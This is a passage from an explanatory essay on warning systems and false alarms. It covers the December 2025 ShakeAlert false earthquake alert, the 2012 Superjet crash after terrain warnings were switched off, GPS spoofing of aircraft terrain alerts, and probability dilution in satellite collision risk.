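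The sources that seemed to confirm the alert all relied on the same message, so together they were little better evidence than a single phone alert. The earthquake was on the USGS website, other people's phones were buzzing, and at least one television station, KTVU, reported it, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. For someone in Reno, the best independent evidence was that half a minute had passed without the floor shaking.

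Accounts are vague about how quickly USGS withdrew the report. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, says the agency removed it from its website moments later. At 8:12:10, five minutes after the message, the automatic summary still listed the earthquake, so the withdrawal probably took at least that long. Even a correction within one minute would have come too late to spare anyone from taking cover.

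USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (13 January 2026) gives the fullest explanation. Three of the stations gave false readings because communications between Reno and the data processing centres malfunctioned. A fourth had a broken seismometer. The fifth, in a town, picked up local noise, which is common at such stations but rarely strong enough to matter. ShakeAlert's safeguards against signals like these were not sufficient.

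Earlier, Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, had told Graff that a faulty power system at one station contributed to the false alert. Angie Lux, a Berkeley scientist who works on the alert system, said that this station had caused data transmission problems and that the software should have discarded the bad data. The power fault may therefore have started the communications trouble, though the January account does not mention the fault.

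### What agreement among five stations is worth

Some invented rates show how much a common-cause fault can change the value of agreement between stations. Suppose that each of five neighbouring stations gives a false reading strong enough to pass for an earthquake in 1 of every 1,000 minutes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong in the same minute is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, which is about once in 1.9 billion years.

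Now suppose that a communications fault makes three of the stations wrong together in 1 of every 100,000 minutes, or about five minutes a year. The other two must still go wrong separately:

chance that all five are wrong = 0.00001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻¹¹

This is 10,000 times as likely as before, but it would still happen only once in 190,000 years. People should expect to see a false alarm only if the other two stations are also in poor condition. A broken seismometer may keep giving false readings until somebody repairs it. If it gives them in 1 minute of 10, and the noisy town station does so in 1 of 100, the chance of a false alarm in any given minute rises to 10⁻⁸, or once in 190 years, while the seismometer stays broken.

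To turn these rates into a probability, suppose also that a real earthquake of this size strikes the area once in 50 years and always triggers all five stations.

| Cause of false readings | All five wrong together | Probability that the earthquake is real |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent errors | Once in 1.9 billion years | Over 99.9999% |
| Three share a fault, the others are healthy | Once in 190,000 years | 99.97% |
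| Three share a fault, one is broken, one is noisy | Once in 190 years | 79% |

The last row covers a single group of stations. Across 20 groups in equally poor condition, a false agreement would occur about once a decade.

So the number of stations required for an alert matters less than the number of separate faults needed to cause a false one. McGuire told FOX 5 DC that an alert requires at least four sensors, spaced about 20 km apart. The spacing protects against a passing truck, which can't shake four stations at once, but not against a fault in a shared data link. Because one communications fault affected three stations, two separate errors were enough to meet the four-sensor requirement. Counting stations on the same link as one would be a stricter test, but it might delay real alerts where most stations share a link.

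Stations that detect no shaking also provide evidence about whether an earthquake is real. P-waves travel at roughly 6 km a second, so they should reach another ring of stations every three or four seconds. When a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 63 km east of Carson City on 9 December 2024, USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2024) recorded 31 stations in the final message. The false event never had more than five stations. The comparison is of limited use because the final message in 2024 came 36.5 seconds after the earthquake began, and by then many people had already felt it.

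### The cost of waiting for more stations

The first message in the 2024 Nevada earthquake went out after 16.3 seconds. By then the shaking had spread 58 km, at about 3.6 km a second. Carson City got about 2 seconds of warning and Reno about 6. If the software had waited another 5 seconds for data from more stations, Carson City would have had no warning and Reno 1 second. The area shaken before any message went out would have been about 70% larger.

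Waiting for confirmation is riskiest when there are few stations near the source. On 5 December 2024 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in northern California, where the nearest stations were all on one side of it. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, found that EPIC produced its first estimate 15 seconds after the earthquake began, with a magnitude of only 5.6. FinDer followed at 18 seconds. About five million alerts reached phones, and the longest possible warnings before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds, depending on the place. Requiring FinDer to agree would have shortened the warning by three seconds, which is more than half of it in places that had at most 5 seconds.

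Requiring two physically different kinds of sensor, as American missile warning does, would have been worse. Satellite positioning data did not meet the threshold for contributing to an alert even in the earthquake off Cape Mendocino, so they would not help confirm a magnitude 5.9. Throwing out suspicious readings is not always safe either. In the Cape Mendocino earthquake, one station gave a spurious early trigger that, by luck, kept the estimated location, and therefore the magnitude, accurate.

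ShakeAlert's developers had already seen the opposite failure, in which people get too little warning of strong shaking. In early testing, they concentrated on matching the official earthquake catalogue, which drove false alerts down to very low rates. In July 2019, two large earthquakes struck near Ridgecrest in southern California. According to McGuire and colleagues, the system could not have given significant warning to places with strong shaking in the first, a magnitude 6.4, and could have given usable warning to only about 25–30% of such places in the second, a magnitude 7.1. Data transmission problems were partly to blame there too. The developers afterwards added tests that reward long warning times.

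A better compromise is to delay alerts only in places far enough from the epicentre that a short wait does little harm. At 3.6 km a second, S-waves would take about a minute and a half to travel the 200 miles or so to the Bay Area, so alerts there could have been held for another ten seconds with little loss. The current version of ShakeAlert has a procedure called Alert Pause, which trades speed near the epicentre against accuracy farther away, but it did not stop the false alert from reaching the Bay Area. Raising the magnitude threshold to about 5.5, which McGuire and colleagues think there is room to do, would not have stopped it either, because the false earthquake was a 5.9.

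### The record and the repairs

ShakeAlert's record was excellent until that morning. In *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024) counted 95 events at magnitude 4.5 or above between October 2019 and September 2023, of which 94 were real earthquakes. By December 2025 the MyShake team reported more than 170 real alerts. Robert de Groot of USGS told KQED that the December alert was the first "through and through" false delivery from something in the field.

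Whether the December 2025 alert was the first false one depends on what counts as a false alert. One of the 95 events was not an earthquake, and University at Albany's *CEHC Professor Examines Earthquake Post-Alert Messaging Following False Alarm* describes research on an earlier false alert. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) also counts 12 misses up to September 2023, seven because the system got the location wrong and five because it underestimated the magnitude.

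ShakeAlert's record of more than 170 real alerts and one or two false ones suggests that a new alert is about 99% likely to be real. That estimate is too high for the December alert, which was issued under different conditions. Many of the system's past errors came from the edges of its network, and this alert came from a handful of stations near the California–Nevada border, outside the area that ShakeAlert serves. The record also comes mostly from days when the data links worked.

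A week after the alert, five members of Congress from California sent a letter demanding to know why several stations would report shaking when there was none, what safeguards existed, how USGS was working with emergency managers, and what criteria governed alerts (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the error to federal funding cuts and layoffs, while the Interior Department called it purely technical. The January account explains the false shaking reports well, but it does not describe the safeguards or explain why they failed, and it neither supports nor rules out a link to the cuts.

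Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations after the alert, which prevents a repeat but leaves less data for detecting a real earthquake there. In January, USGS was still working on changing how the software recognises false triggers without slowing it down. According to the general standard described in Smith, Graves and McGuire's *Earthquake Early Warning Testing* (2026), such changes should improve warning time or accuracy while adding as little complexity as possible. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026) reports a plan to extend ShakeAlert to the whole state, with a request to Congress for money in fiscal year 2028. The extension would add stations, which would help most if their data did not all travel by the same route.

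A separate series of false detections occurred on one evening in March 2026. SFist reported that they showed earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8 at several places in and off northern California. These magnitudes were too small to trigger public alerts, and the cause of the false detections is unconfirmed.

### How people respond to false alerts

People say they are fairly tolerant of false earthquake alerts. Bostrom, McBride and colleagues (2022), in *Great expectations for earthquake early warnings on the United States West Coast*, surveyed about 3,300 adults in February 2021. About 24% expected to be annoyed by a false alarm and 32% by a missed alert, and most would still want the system if it sometimes made either mistake. However, respondents were predicting their reactions, and most had never heard of ShakeAlert.

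Israel's warning system issued a false earthquake alert on 26 October 2024, when the army blew up an underground site in southern Lebanon. According to the conference poster *early-warning alert in Israel due to a 370 T explosion* (2025), the system estimated a magnitude of 5.2 within four seconds, though the energy matched only a 3.6. As with the Norwegian rocket of 1995, the sensors had detected a real event. More sensors might have corrected the estimates of its size and location, but not the mistake about its cause.

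The alert reached over a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards and found that most remained motivated to follow earthquake warnings. Respondents were less forgiving of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts, after a year of almost daily missile alerts. This was the country's first public earthquake alert, so the survey can't show how people would feel after a fifth or tenth mistake. People who say they would take cover also may not do so, and experiments on operators and alarms can measure that gap better.

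It makes sense for someone near the epicentre to tolerate false alerts. Like sheltering on the space station, taking cover takes so little time and effort that even an alert that is probably false is worth obeying. In June 2026, ShakeAlert overestimated a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake in California and alerted people in Reno, more than 180 miles away. Rowe similarly told Palma (2026), in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, that she would rather get an unneeded alert than miss one that mattered.

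The argument is much weaker for people alerted far from the reported epicenter. Taking cover in San Francisco would have prevented almost no harm even if the Nevada earthquake had been real, and needless alerts can themselves cause harm. *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off* estimates that harm for Israel from data on indirect injuries during missile attacks.

After a false alert, people also want to know quickly what went wrong, and over 40% of Bostrom and colleagues' respondents would want to know immediately. In the Albany research, people were confused about why the earlier alert had gone out and what officials were "investigating". In December 2025 USGS told the public within hours that there had been no earthquake, but it didn't give its account of the five stations until 40 days later.

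## Terrain warnings to pilots in cloud

An earthquake alert is worth obeying even when it is probably false, because taking cover takes so little effort. The rule for pilots who hear a terrain warning in cloud is stricter. They must climb at once, even if they have reasons to think the warning is wrong, and find out afterwards whether there was a mountain. On 9 May 2012, an experienced test pilot demonstrating a Sukhoi Superjet in Indonesia had reasons to think the warnings were wrong and switched them off. The aircraft hit a mountain 28 seconds later, killing all 45 people on board.

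Whether pilots should obey each warning immediately or judge it first depends on how good their judgment is when the warning sounds and how often warnings are false. Interference with satellite navigation has made false warnings much more common on some routes.

### How the system detects a mountain

Early ground proximity warning systems relied mainly on a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below. They could detect ground rising quickly under the aircraft, but not a cliff ahead of it. A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) can also warn of terrain ahead. In the version the manufacturer Honeywell describes, a computer combines the aircraft's position, altitude and speed with stored databases of terrain, obstacles and runways to predict a collision.

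The terrain warning system is conventional automation, not AI. It calculates its forward-looking warning from the aircraft's estimated position on a stored map, without a sensor pointed at the mountain. An error in the position or the map can produce a false warning, or no warning of a real mountain.

The National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012), the official Indonesian account of the Superjet crash, explains how the aircraft's terrain warning system worked. The system projected the flight path up to two minutes ahead. In straight flight, it searched a narrow strip of ground. The strip began as a circle around the aircraft, to allow for errors in position, and widened by 1.5 degrees on each side. A wider strip would have triggered warnings about mountains that the aircraft was going to pass safely. In a turn, the system searched the ground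 under the projected turn, up to 90 degrees round. It also modelled how well the aircraft could climb at its current weight and engine power.

Designers have to choose how much clearance from terrain to require. *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.010 Required Functions and Interfaces*, a standard from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls for less clearance near a runway, where normal landings would otherwise set off alerts. This removes false alarms but leaves less protection against a mistake on approach.

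Alerts come at two levels. An amber caution means the crew must correct the flight path promptly, and a red warning, usually with the words "pull up", means they must climb immediately. On the Superjet, the warning "avoid terrain" meant that climbing might not be enough and the crew might also have to turn.

### The rule and its exception

CAA's *CAT.OP.MPA.290 Ground proximity detection*, the British regulator's version of the European rule, requires the pilot flying to act immediately to restore safe flight. Under the accompanying guidance, CAA's *GM1 CAT.OP.MPA.290 Ground proximity detection*, the crew responds to a warning by climbing without delay. They keep climbing, even if the warning stops, until they can see that the aircraft will clear the terrain or they have passed the safe altitude for the area.

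Pilots may treat a terrain warning as a caution only if they are flying by day in clear conditions and it is immediately obvious that the aircraft is in no danger. IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells crews flying at night or in cloud to react immediately to cautions as well as warnings: "Do not delay reaction for diagnosis."

The exception depends on independent evidence. A pilot who can see the ground has information that doesn't come from the terrain database or the navigation system. In cloud, the pilot mostly has a belief about where the aircraft is, and an error in that belief may be what put the aircraft in danger.

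The CAA guidance also separates false alerts, which a fault probably caused, from nuisance alerts, which were appropriate but unnecessary because the crew could tell independently that they were safe. Under the guidance, these labels are for reports written after the event, not for crews to apply while the alert is sounding.

EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-CAT* (2025) left the European guidance on responding to warnings unchanged and added a training scenario called the "virtual mountain", in which the warning comes as a surprise. Surprise matters because a pilot who spends ten seconds wondering what is happening is in effect judging the warning before acting on it.

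### The last minutes of the Superjet

The Superjet left Jakarta's Halim airport on the second of two demonstration flights that day, with potential customers on board. The captain had planned to fly at 10,000 feet but asked to descend to 6,000 to prepare for landing. The published minimum safe altitude was 6,900 feet within 25 nautical miles of the airport's navigation beacon and 13,200 feet beyond that.

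The controller approved the descent while handling 13 other aircraft without an assistant. His display listed the flight as an Su-30, a military jet, because the database had no entry for the Superjet. His radar could have given its own low-altitude warning, but nobody had entered the terrain around Mount Salak into the system.

The captain began a right-hand circle to lose height, using the autopilot's heading selector. He then talked with a potential customer in the cockpit about fuel consumption. When the aircraft reached the last heading he had selected, it stopped turning and flew south out of the circle. The pilots seem to have thought it was still turning, since the co-pilot said five seconds later that he would call the controller once the turn was complete.

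| Time (UTC) | Seconds from first warning | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 07:32:44 | −4 | The aircraft begins another right turn |
| 07:32:48 | 0 | "Terrain ahead, pull up" |
| 07:32:50 | 2 | The first of six "avoid terrain" warnings |
| 07:32:51 | 3 | The co-pilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 07:32:58 | 10 | The captain switches off the forward-looking warnings |
| 07:33:12 | 24 | The last moment to begin a successful recovery |
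| 07:33:19 | 31 | A warning that the landing gear is not down |
| 07:33:26 | 38 | Impact at about 6,000 feet |

The 24-second limit comes from simulator tests in which Russian test pilots replayed the flight. When the captain switched off the warnings, he still had 14 seconds to start a climb.

The captain's only recorded explanation was "may be ... data base". Several things made a database fault seem plausible. About two minutes earlier, he had shown the customer the terrain display and remarked that there was no problem with terrain at that moment, and the customer had agreed that it was flat. The controller had approved the altitude, and cloud probably hid the mountain. The captain also knew the equipment unusually well, having been the lead test pilot for its certification and taken part in nine test flights totalling almost 24 hours. The manufacturer's manual allowed pilots to switch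 off the forward-looking function if they doubted its reliability, though it also required immediate action after a red warning.

But almost none of this was evidence about the ground ahead. When the display looked clear, the aircraft had been heading north-east, towards the flat land near the coast, and the customer's remark probably referred to the same view. The display and the remark would have been the same with or without a mountain to the south. The controller's approval was also weak evidence, because Indonesian procedures left pilots responsible for avoiding terrain unless radar controllers were directing their course. One chart on board gave the mountain's height but showed little other terrain.

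The database theory also undermined the captain's best reason for feeling safe, because if the database was unreliable, the clear display two minutes earlier was not evidence that the area was flat.

Switching off the system removed evidence that might have shown him his mistake. In the simulator, the warning automatically brought up a map with a solid red area one to three nautical miles away, to the right of the aircraft's track, and the red area disappeared when the pilots switched the system off. On the actual flight, nobody in the cockpit spoke for 20 seconds after the system was switched off.

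The landing gear warning then provided some independent evidence, because it depended on the radio altimeter and not on the terrain database. The altimeter had detected ground less than 800 feet below. But the warning came seven seconds too late for a recovery. Confirmation from a different sensor would also have been slow in Petrov's case, since his superiors would have had to wait for radar.

### Why obeying first works better in cloud

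Crews rarely fly towards a mountain they know about, so they usually feel safe even when a warning is real. Because they also feel safe when a warning is false, their confidence is weak evidence of whether it is real.

Suppose that crews feel sure they are clear of terrain in 95% of false warnings and 90% of real ones. If a warning is equally likely to be real or false before they consider that feeling, the feeling should lower the probability that it is real only from 50% to about 49%. A captain's long experience doesn't help much if he is mistaken about where he is.

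Ignoring a real warning also does far more harm than climbing needlessly. Take 1,000 warnings in cloud, of which 100 are real (again, the figures are invented). Crews who always obey make 900 needless climbs. Suppose that crews who judge each warning for themselves dismiss 90% of the false ones and only 5% of the real ones. They avoid 810 needless climbs but lose five aircraft. Their approach would be better only if losing an aircraft were less bad than making 162 needless climbs, and crews who reach the right answer too late would add to the losses.

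The rule therefore makes sense even if most warnings are false, as long as a climb is safe and causes little disruption, and the crew has no quick, independent way to rule out terrain.

Accident figures suggest that the warnings save lives, but don't show how many. In a commonly quoted comparison, large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal crashes into terrain a year before ground proximity warnings were introduced, and about two a year by the mid-1970s. The United States only began requiring the equipment on large airliners around then, so the warnings cannot explain all of the fall. The figures also don't account for the number of flights, and radar coverage, landing aids and training were changing too.

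Forward-looking systems came later. A US rule of March 2000 gave operators of turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats until March 2005 to install them, according to NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*. Comparing the years before and after is again difficult, and a working system can't prevent a crash if the crew continues despite its warnings. In 2010 the crew of a Polish government aircraft kept descending through terrain warnings while trying to land at Smolensk in Russia, and the crash killed 96 people. The airfield wasn't in the system's database, so the crew had some reason to expect alerts even on a safe approach.

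### False warnings from satellite interference

In the 2000s, engineers reduced false warnings by linking the terrain computer directly to GPS. Airbus' *Terrain awareness and warning systems operations based on GPS data* explains that position errors from the flight management computer had caused false alerts and unnecessary aborted landings. But the direct link also made the terrain computer depend heavily on GPS signals, which outsiders can jam or fake.

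Jamming blocks satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeit ones that give the aircraft a false position. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) shows GPS signal losses rising from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures do not count false terrain warnings. The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025) reports Dutch figures of 983 spoofing cases in the first ten months of 2024.

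Counts of the warnings themselves are rarer. Thai Airways figures for 2024 and 2025 show spoofing on 499 of 2,793 flights and 255 "terrain pull up" events, about one for every two spoofed flights. One airline's figures don't establish a worldwide rate, but a pilot who flies its routes regularly may hear many more false warnings than real ones.

About 82% of the airline's GPS loss and spoofing events happened in cruise. The case for obeying first is weakest there, because an airliner at 35,000 feet is well above the summit of Everest. Its pressure altimeter doesn't use satellites, so it provides independent evidence, day or night, that no mountain is near. A sudden climb is also more dangerous in cruise. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) reports that some false "pull up" alerts led crews to climb rapidly without coordinating with controllers, and notes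 that terrain warnings take priority over alerts about other aircraft.

The exception for clear daylight doesn't cover a crew cruising at night. A second exception would make sense for aircraft whose pressure altitude puts them far above any terrain within reach. An exception for aircraft that had recently been spoofed would be much riskier. IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), from the international pilots' federation, warns that the effects can last long after the interference, even into a later flight. A crew that has rightly dismissed a warning in cruise may therefore hear another while descending through cloud, when the aircraft's altitude no longer rules out hitting a mountain.

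Switching off the forward-looking function stops its false warnings, but also any real ones, until the crew turns it back on. A workshop hosted by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, listed crews flying with the terrain system switched off among the effects of interference (ICAO, 2026).

GPS interference can also suppress terrain warnings when no one has turned them off. In May 2026 an air ambulance hit the Capitan Mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise had knocked out its GPS, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026). This does not show that a missing warning caused the crash, because losing GPS also makes it harder for pilots to know where they are.

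### What false alarms do to people

Pilots' organisations worry that crews will get used to ignoring the system. OpsGroup, an association of people who work in international flight operations, convened a workgroup on spoofing in 2024. The workgroup called the number of false alerts "astounding" and named the degraded terrain warning as its greatest safety concern. Ron Hay, president of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, told CNN that the problem was "becoming normalized".

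Experiments give the worry some support. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss and colleagues had students work on a demanding task while alarms of varying reliability went off. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

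Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell which alarms are real. If one alarm in four is real and people respond to one in four, they miss three-quarters of the real dangers. If responding does more good than harm on average, they should respond every time. But the students faced nothing like the risk of a crash, and pilots train for these warnings, so the experiment shows a tendency but not how often crews would ignore a "pull up" warning.

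Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004) distinguishes two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting when it warns, and reliance means assuming there is no hazard when it doesn't. The Superjet captain relied on the system when its display was clear, then did not comply when it warned him. In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested how errors affect this dependence in 32 students who were tracking a target and monitoring a system. False alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, while misses seemed to affect only reliance. False alarms also harmed overall performance more than misses did.

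The best evidence on the other side comes from controllers at work. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts about possible collisions between aircraft at five American air traffic control centres. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored real ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

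Controllers could do this because they had the aircraft on radar and could judge a conflict for themselves. Their record is therefore encouraging for pilots in clear daylight, but less so for pilots in cloud, who cannot see the mountain.

### Believing a warning and accepting it

The rule can still work for a pilot who no longer believes the warnings after years of false alarms, because following it doesn't require belief. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think. People can't believe something at will, but they can choose what to accept. A lawyer, for example, can accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial without believing in it.

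The captain's "may be" suggests that he only half believed the database was at fault, but he acted as if he were certain. Under the rule, he could have kept doubting the database while accepting, for the next minute, that a mountain was ahead.

A critic can reply that acceptance adds nothing here. A pilot who thinks there is a 5% chance of a mountain should climb because 5% is far above the action threshold, and can do so without pretending that the mountain is certain. Acceptance may also commit the pilot to too much. Cohen held that people who accept a claim must also accept whatever they can see follows from it. A pilot at 35,000 feet who accepts that there is terrain ahead would then have to accept that the altimeter is wrong by more than a mile.

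The critic is right that the case for the rule rests on probabilities and consequences. But a startled pilot has no time to estimate them, and the students in Bliss's experiment show what can happen when people respond according to how confident they are. Acceptance better describes what training has to produce, provided that it covers a single decision and not everything the pilot thinks about the flight. The CAA guidance sets such a limit. Once the aircraft is above the safe altitude, a crew that still can't see the ground checks its position and altimeter settings, and can then ask whether there was really high ground nearby.

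## Collision warnings between satellites

Pilots in cloud have seconds to respond to a terrain warning, which doesn't include the likelihood of a crash. Satellite operators usually have days, and their warnings include an estimated probability of collision. Many operators consider moving a satellite if this probability exceeds a fixed threshold, commonly 1 in 10,000. This rule resembles the action threshold, but when tracking data are poor, the estimated probability can stay below the fixed threshold even if two objects are about to collide.

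The warnings come from conventional calculation, and machine learning so far plays a small part. Operators almost never learn whether a particular warning was right. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, count only one collision as a missed detection, the one between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 in 2009. (A conjunction is a close approach between two objects in orbit.)

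### From tracking data to a probability

Radars and telescopes track objects in orbit, and many working satellites also measure their own positions by GPS. Software fits an orbit to the measurements and projects it forward. It also estimates the size and direction of the likely errors in the projection, which it records in a table of numbers called a covariance matrix. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) puts typical errors at hundreds of metres, growing to kilometres more than a week ahead. The objects are usually a few metres across.

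The US military screens its catalogue of orbits for close approaches and sends operators a message about each one, with both objects' predicted positions and covariances. Operators use these to work out the risk. The objects usually pass each other so fast that their paths are practically straight, so analysts can work in a plane at right angles to the relative motion. They put one object at the centre and measure the predicted miss distance, *D*, from there to the point where the other is predicted to cross the plane. They then draw a sphere around each object and add the two radii to get a combined radius, *R*. If the true crossing point is within *R* of the centre, they count it as a collision.

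The standard calculation spreads the possible crossing points around the predicted one in a bell curve. If the spread is equal in every direction, with standard deviation *S*, then:

collision probability = (1 / 2πS²) ∬ exp(−[(x − D)² + y²] / 2S²) dx dy, over the disc x² + y² ≤ R²

When *S* is several times *R*, the bell curve is almost flat across the disc, and the integral is close to its height there multiplied by the disc's area:

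collision probability ≈ (R² / 2S²) × exp(−D² / 2S²)

Real position errors are usually much larger along the direction of travel, so analysts use a different spread for each axis. In *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, Newman (2025) explains that NASA and the US military are expected to get different risk values for the same close approach because they use different data, and that neither is wrong.

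### Why worse data make the danger look smaller

The table gives the collision probability for two predictions, a miss by five times the combined radius and a direct hit.

| Position error, in combined radii | Predicted miss of 5 radii | Predicted direct hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 3.5 | 1.5% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

With very good data, a predicted miss of five radii is almost certainly a miss. As the error grows, the data become more consistent with a collision, and the collision probability rises to a peak of about 1.5% when the error is about 3.5 radii. After that it falls, because the bell curve spreads over a larger area and the disc covers a smaller share of it. Analysts call this probability dilution. In general, the peak comes when *S* is about 0.7 times *D*.

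A low probability can mean either that good data show a miss or that the data are too poor to show anything. At a tracking error of 50 radii, even a predicted direct hit gets only 0.02%, the same as a predicted miss, because the probability then depends mostly on the tracking error rather than on where the objects are going.

Operators see the probability of a collision change as new data arrive. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose probability of hitting Earth rose and then fell as astronomers refined its orbit. Such a rise is sometimes alarming, but the probability can keep rising until the closest approach without a collision, as it did when the NASA satellite TIMED, which cannot manoeuvre, passed the defunct Cosmos 2221.

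### How often a real collision would stay below the threshold

Suppose that two objects are heading for a direct hit. Tracking errors will usually make the software predict a miss, and the chance that the predicted miss exceeds *D* is exp(−D² / 2S²). An operator with threshold *T* dismisses the warning if the predicted miss is large enough to bring the collision probability below *T*. Putting that distance into the formula gives:

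chance of dismissing a direct hit ≈ 2TS² / R²

Carpenter and colleagues simulated a direct hit between two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres, and generated 10,000 predictions of it with an error of 100 metres. About 2% of the predictions gave a collision probability below 1 in 10,000. Anyone who assumed that a warning threshold of 1 in 10,000 would dismiss only 1 in 10,000 real collisions would therefore be wrong by a factor of about 200.

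The share of collisions missed rises quickly as the position error grows. In 2017 Balch and colleagues examined the threshold that a NASA team then used for high-risk events, a collision probability of 4.4 in 10,000. They found that it would detect 91% of direct hits when the error was 10 times the objects' combined radius, 65% at 20 times and none above about 34 times. For objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, the threshold would detect no collisions until the error fell below 170 metres.

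This calculation is for a single prediction. If tracking improves before the operator has to decide, the calculated probability of a real impending collision will normally rise above the threshold in time. The main danger is from objects that stay poorly tracked until it is too late to move.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution is a symptom of a general problem with using probabilities to describe uncertain knowledge about a fixed fact. Whether the two satellites are on a collision course is such a fact, and worse tracking doesn't change it. They prove that any ordinary method of turning data into a probability distribution will almost always assign a high probability to certain false statements.

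In symbols, let θ be the true value of the unknown quantity, here the true crossing point, and let X be the data. Let Bel(A) be the probability that the method gives to statement A after seeing the data. Then for any θ, and for any α and *p* between 0 and 1, there is a false statement A such that:

Pr( Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ p

For example, with α = 0.01 and *p* = 0.99, there is always some false statement that has at least a 99% chance of getting a probability of at least 99%.

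The proof starts with a small region around the true value. The distribution the method produces, such as a bell curve, has a finite height, so a small enough region will nearly always contain less than 1% of the probability. The method therefore nearly always gives more than 99% probability to the false statement that the true value lies outside the region. In the same way, a search team with a rough idea of where a ship sank would be almost sure that it was not inside any particular ten-metre circle, including the one that contained the ship.

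For satellites, that circle is the disc of radius *R*. Balch and colleagues blame the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to 1. An analyst with poor data who gives "collision" a low probability has to give "no collision" a high one, though the data support neither. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, develops an alternative in which both can have a low degree of belief.

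They propose a simpler test for operators. The operator draws a region around each satellite's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position with a known high frequency, and considers a manoeuvre whenever the two regions overlap, allowing for the satellites' size. If each region extends four standard deviations, it will contain the true position about 99.9% of the time. Both will do so at least 99.77% of the time, so the test would miss a real collision course at most 0.23% of the time. Worse data make the regions larger and so can never remove a warning.

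### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief updated by evidence, can accept the theorem but deny that it shows a mistake. The theorem is about how often a method misleads when a collision is coming. An operator wants to know how likely a collision is given the data, which also depends on the base rate of collisions.

Carpenter and colleagues estimate the base rate of collisions as the ratio of the collision disc's area to the area that the screening covers, which is often around one in a million. Suppose an operator has a million such close approaches and data too poor to distinguish between them. Dismissing them all would miss the one collision expected among them, a detection rate of zero, but each dismissal would have only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If moving a satellite costs more than a millionth of what a collision would, moving it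 every time would be worse than never moving it.

The theorem also shows only that some false statement will get a high probability. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check whether the affected statements matter in practice, and the dilution table shows that they do in this case.

The harder objection to the Bayesian reply is that the usual calculation lacks a realistic base rate. It treats every crossing point on an infinite plane as equally likely beforehand. Elkantassi and Davison (2021) point out in *Space Oddity?* that this amounts to expecting the second object to pass infinitely far away. Carpenter and colleagues limited the plane to the area screened and found that this usually changes the answer very little. Their finding supports using the usual number as a rough estimate, provided the covariances are accurate.

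The Bayesian reply is convincing about whether to move, but it doesn't address whether to collect more tracking data. A 0.02% probability from excellent data will probably not change much. The same figure from data with an error of 50 radii could become 39% or practically zero after more tracking, so it is a much better reason to request another radar observation. Balch and colleagues also recommend gathering more data before moving, if there is time. Satcat's *Pc Dilution* documents a commercial warning service that flags diluted events, reports the highest probability that any scaling of the covariance would give, and advises operators to consider more tracking.

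### Testing the miss distance instead

Elkantassi and Davison think the paradox comes from misreading the number. The true collision probability is 0 or 1, because the objects will either hit or miss. The calculated value estimates this from noisy data, so it naturally changes with the noise. They argue that the estimate also tends to be too low, because tracking errors on average make the predicted miss distance longer than the true one.

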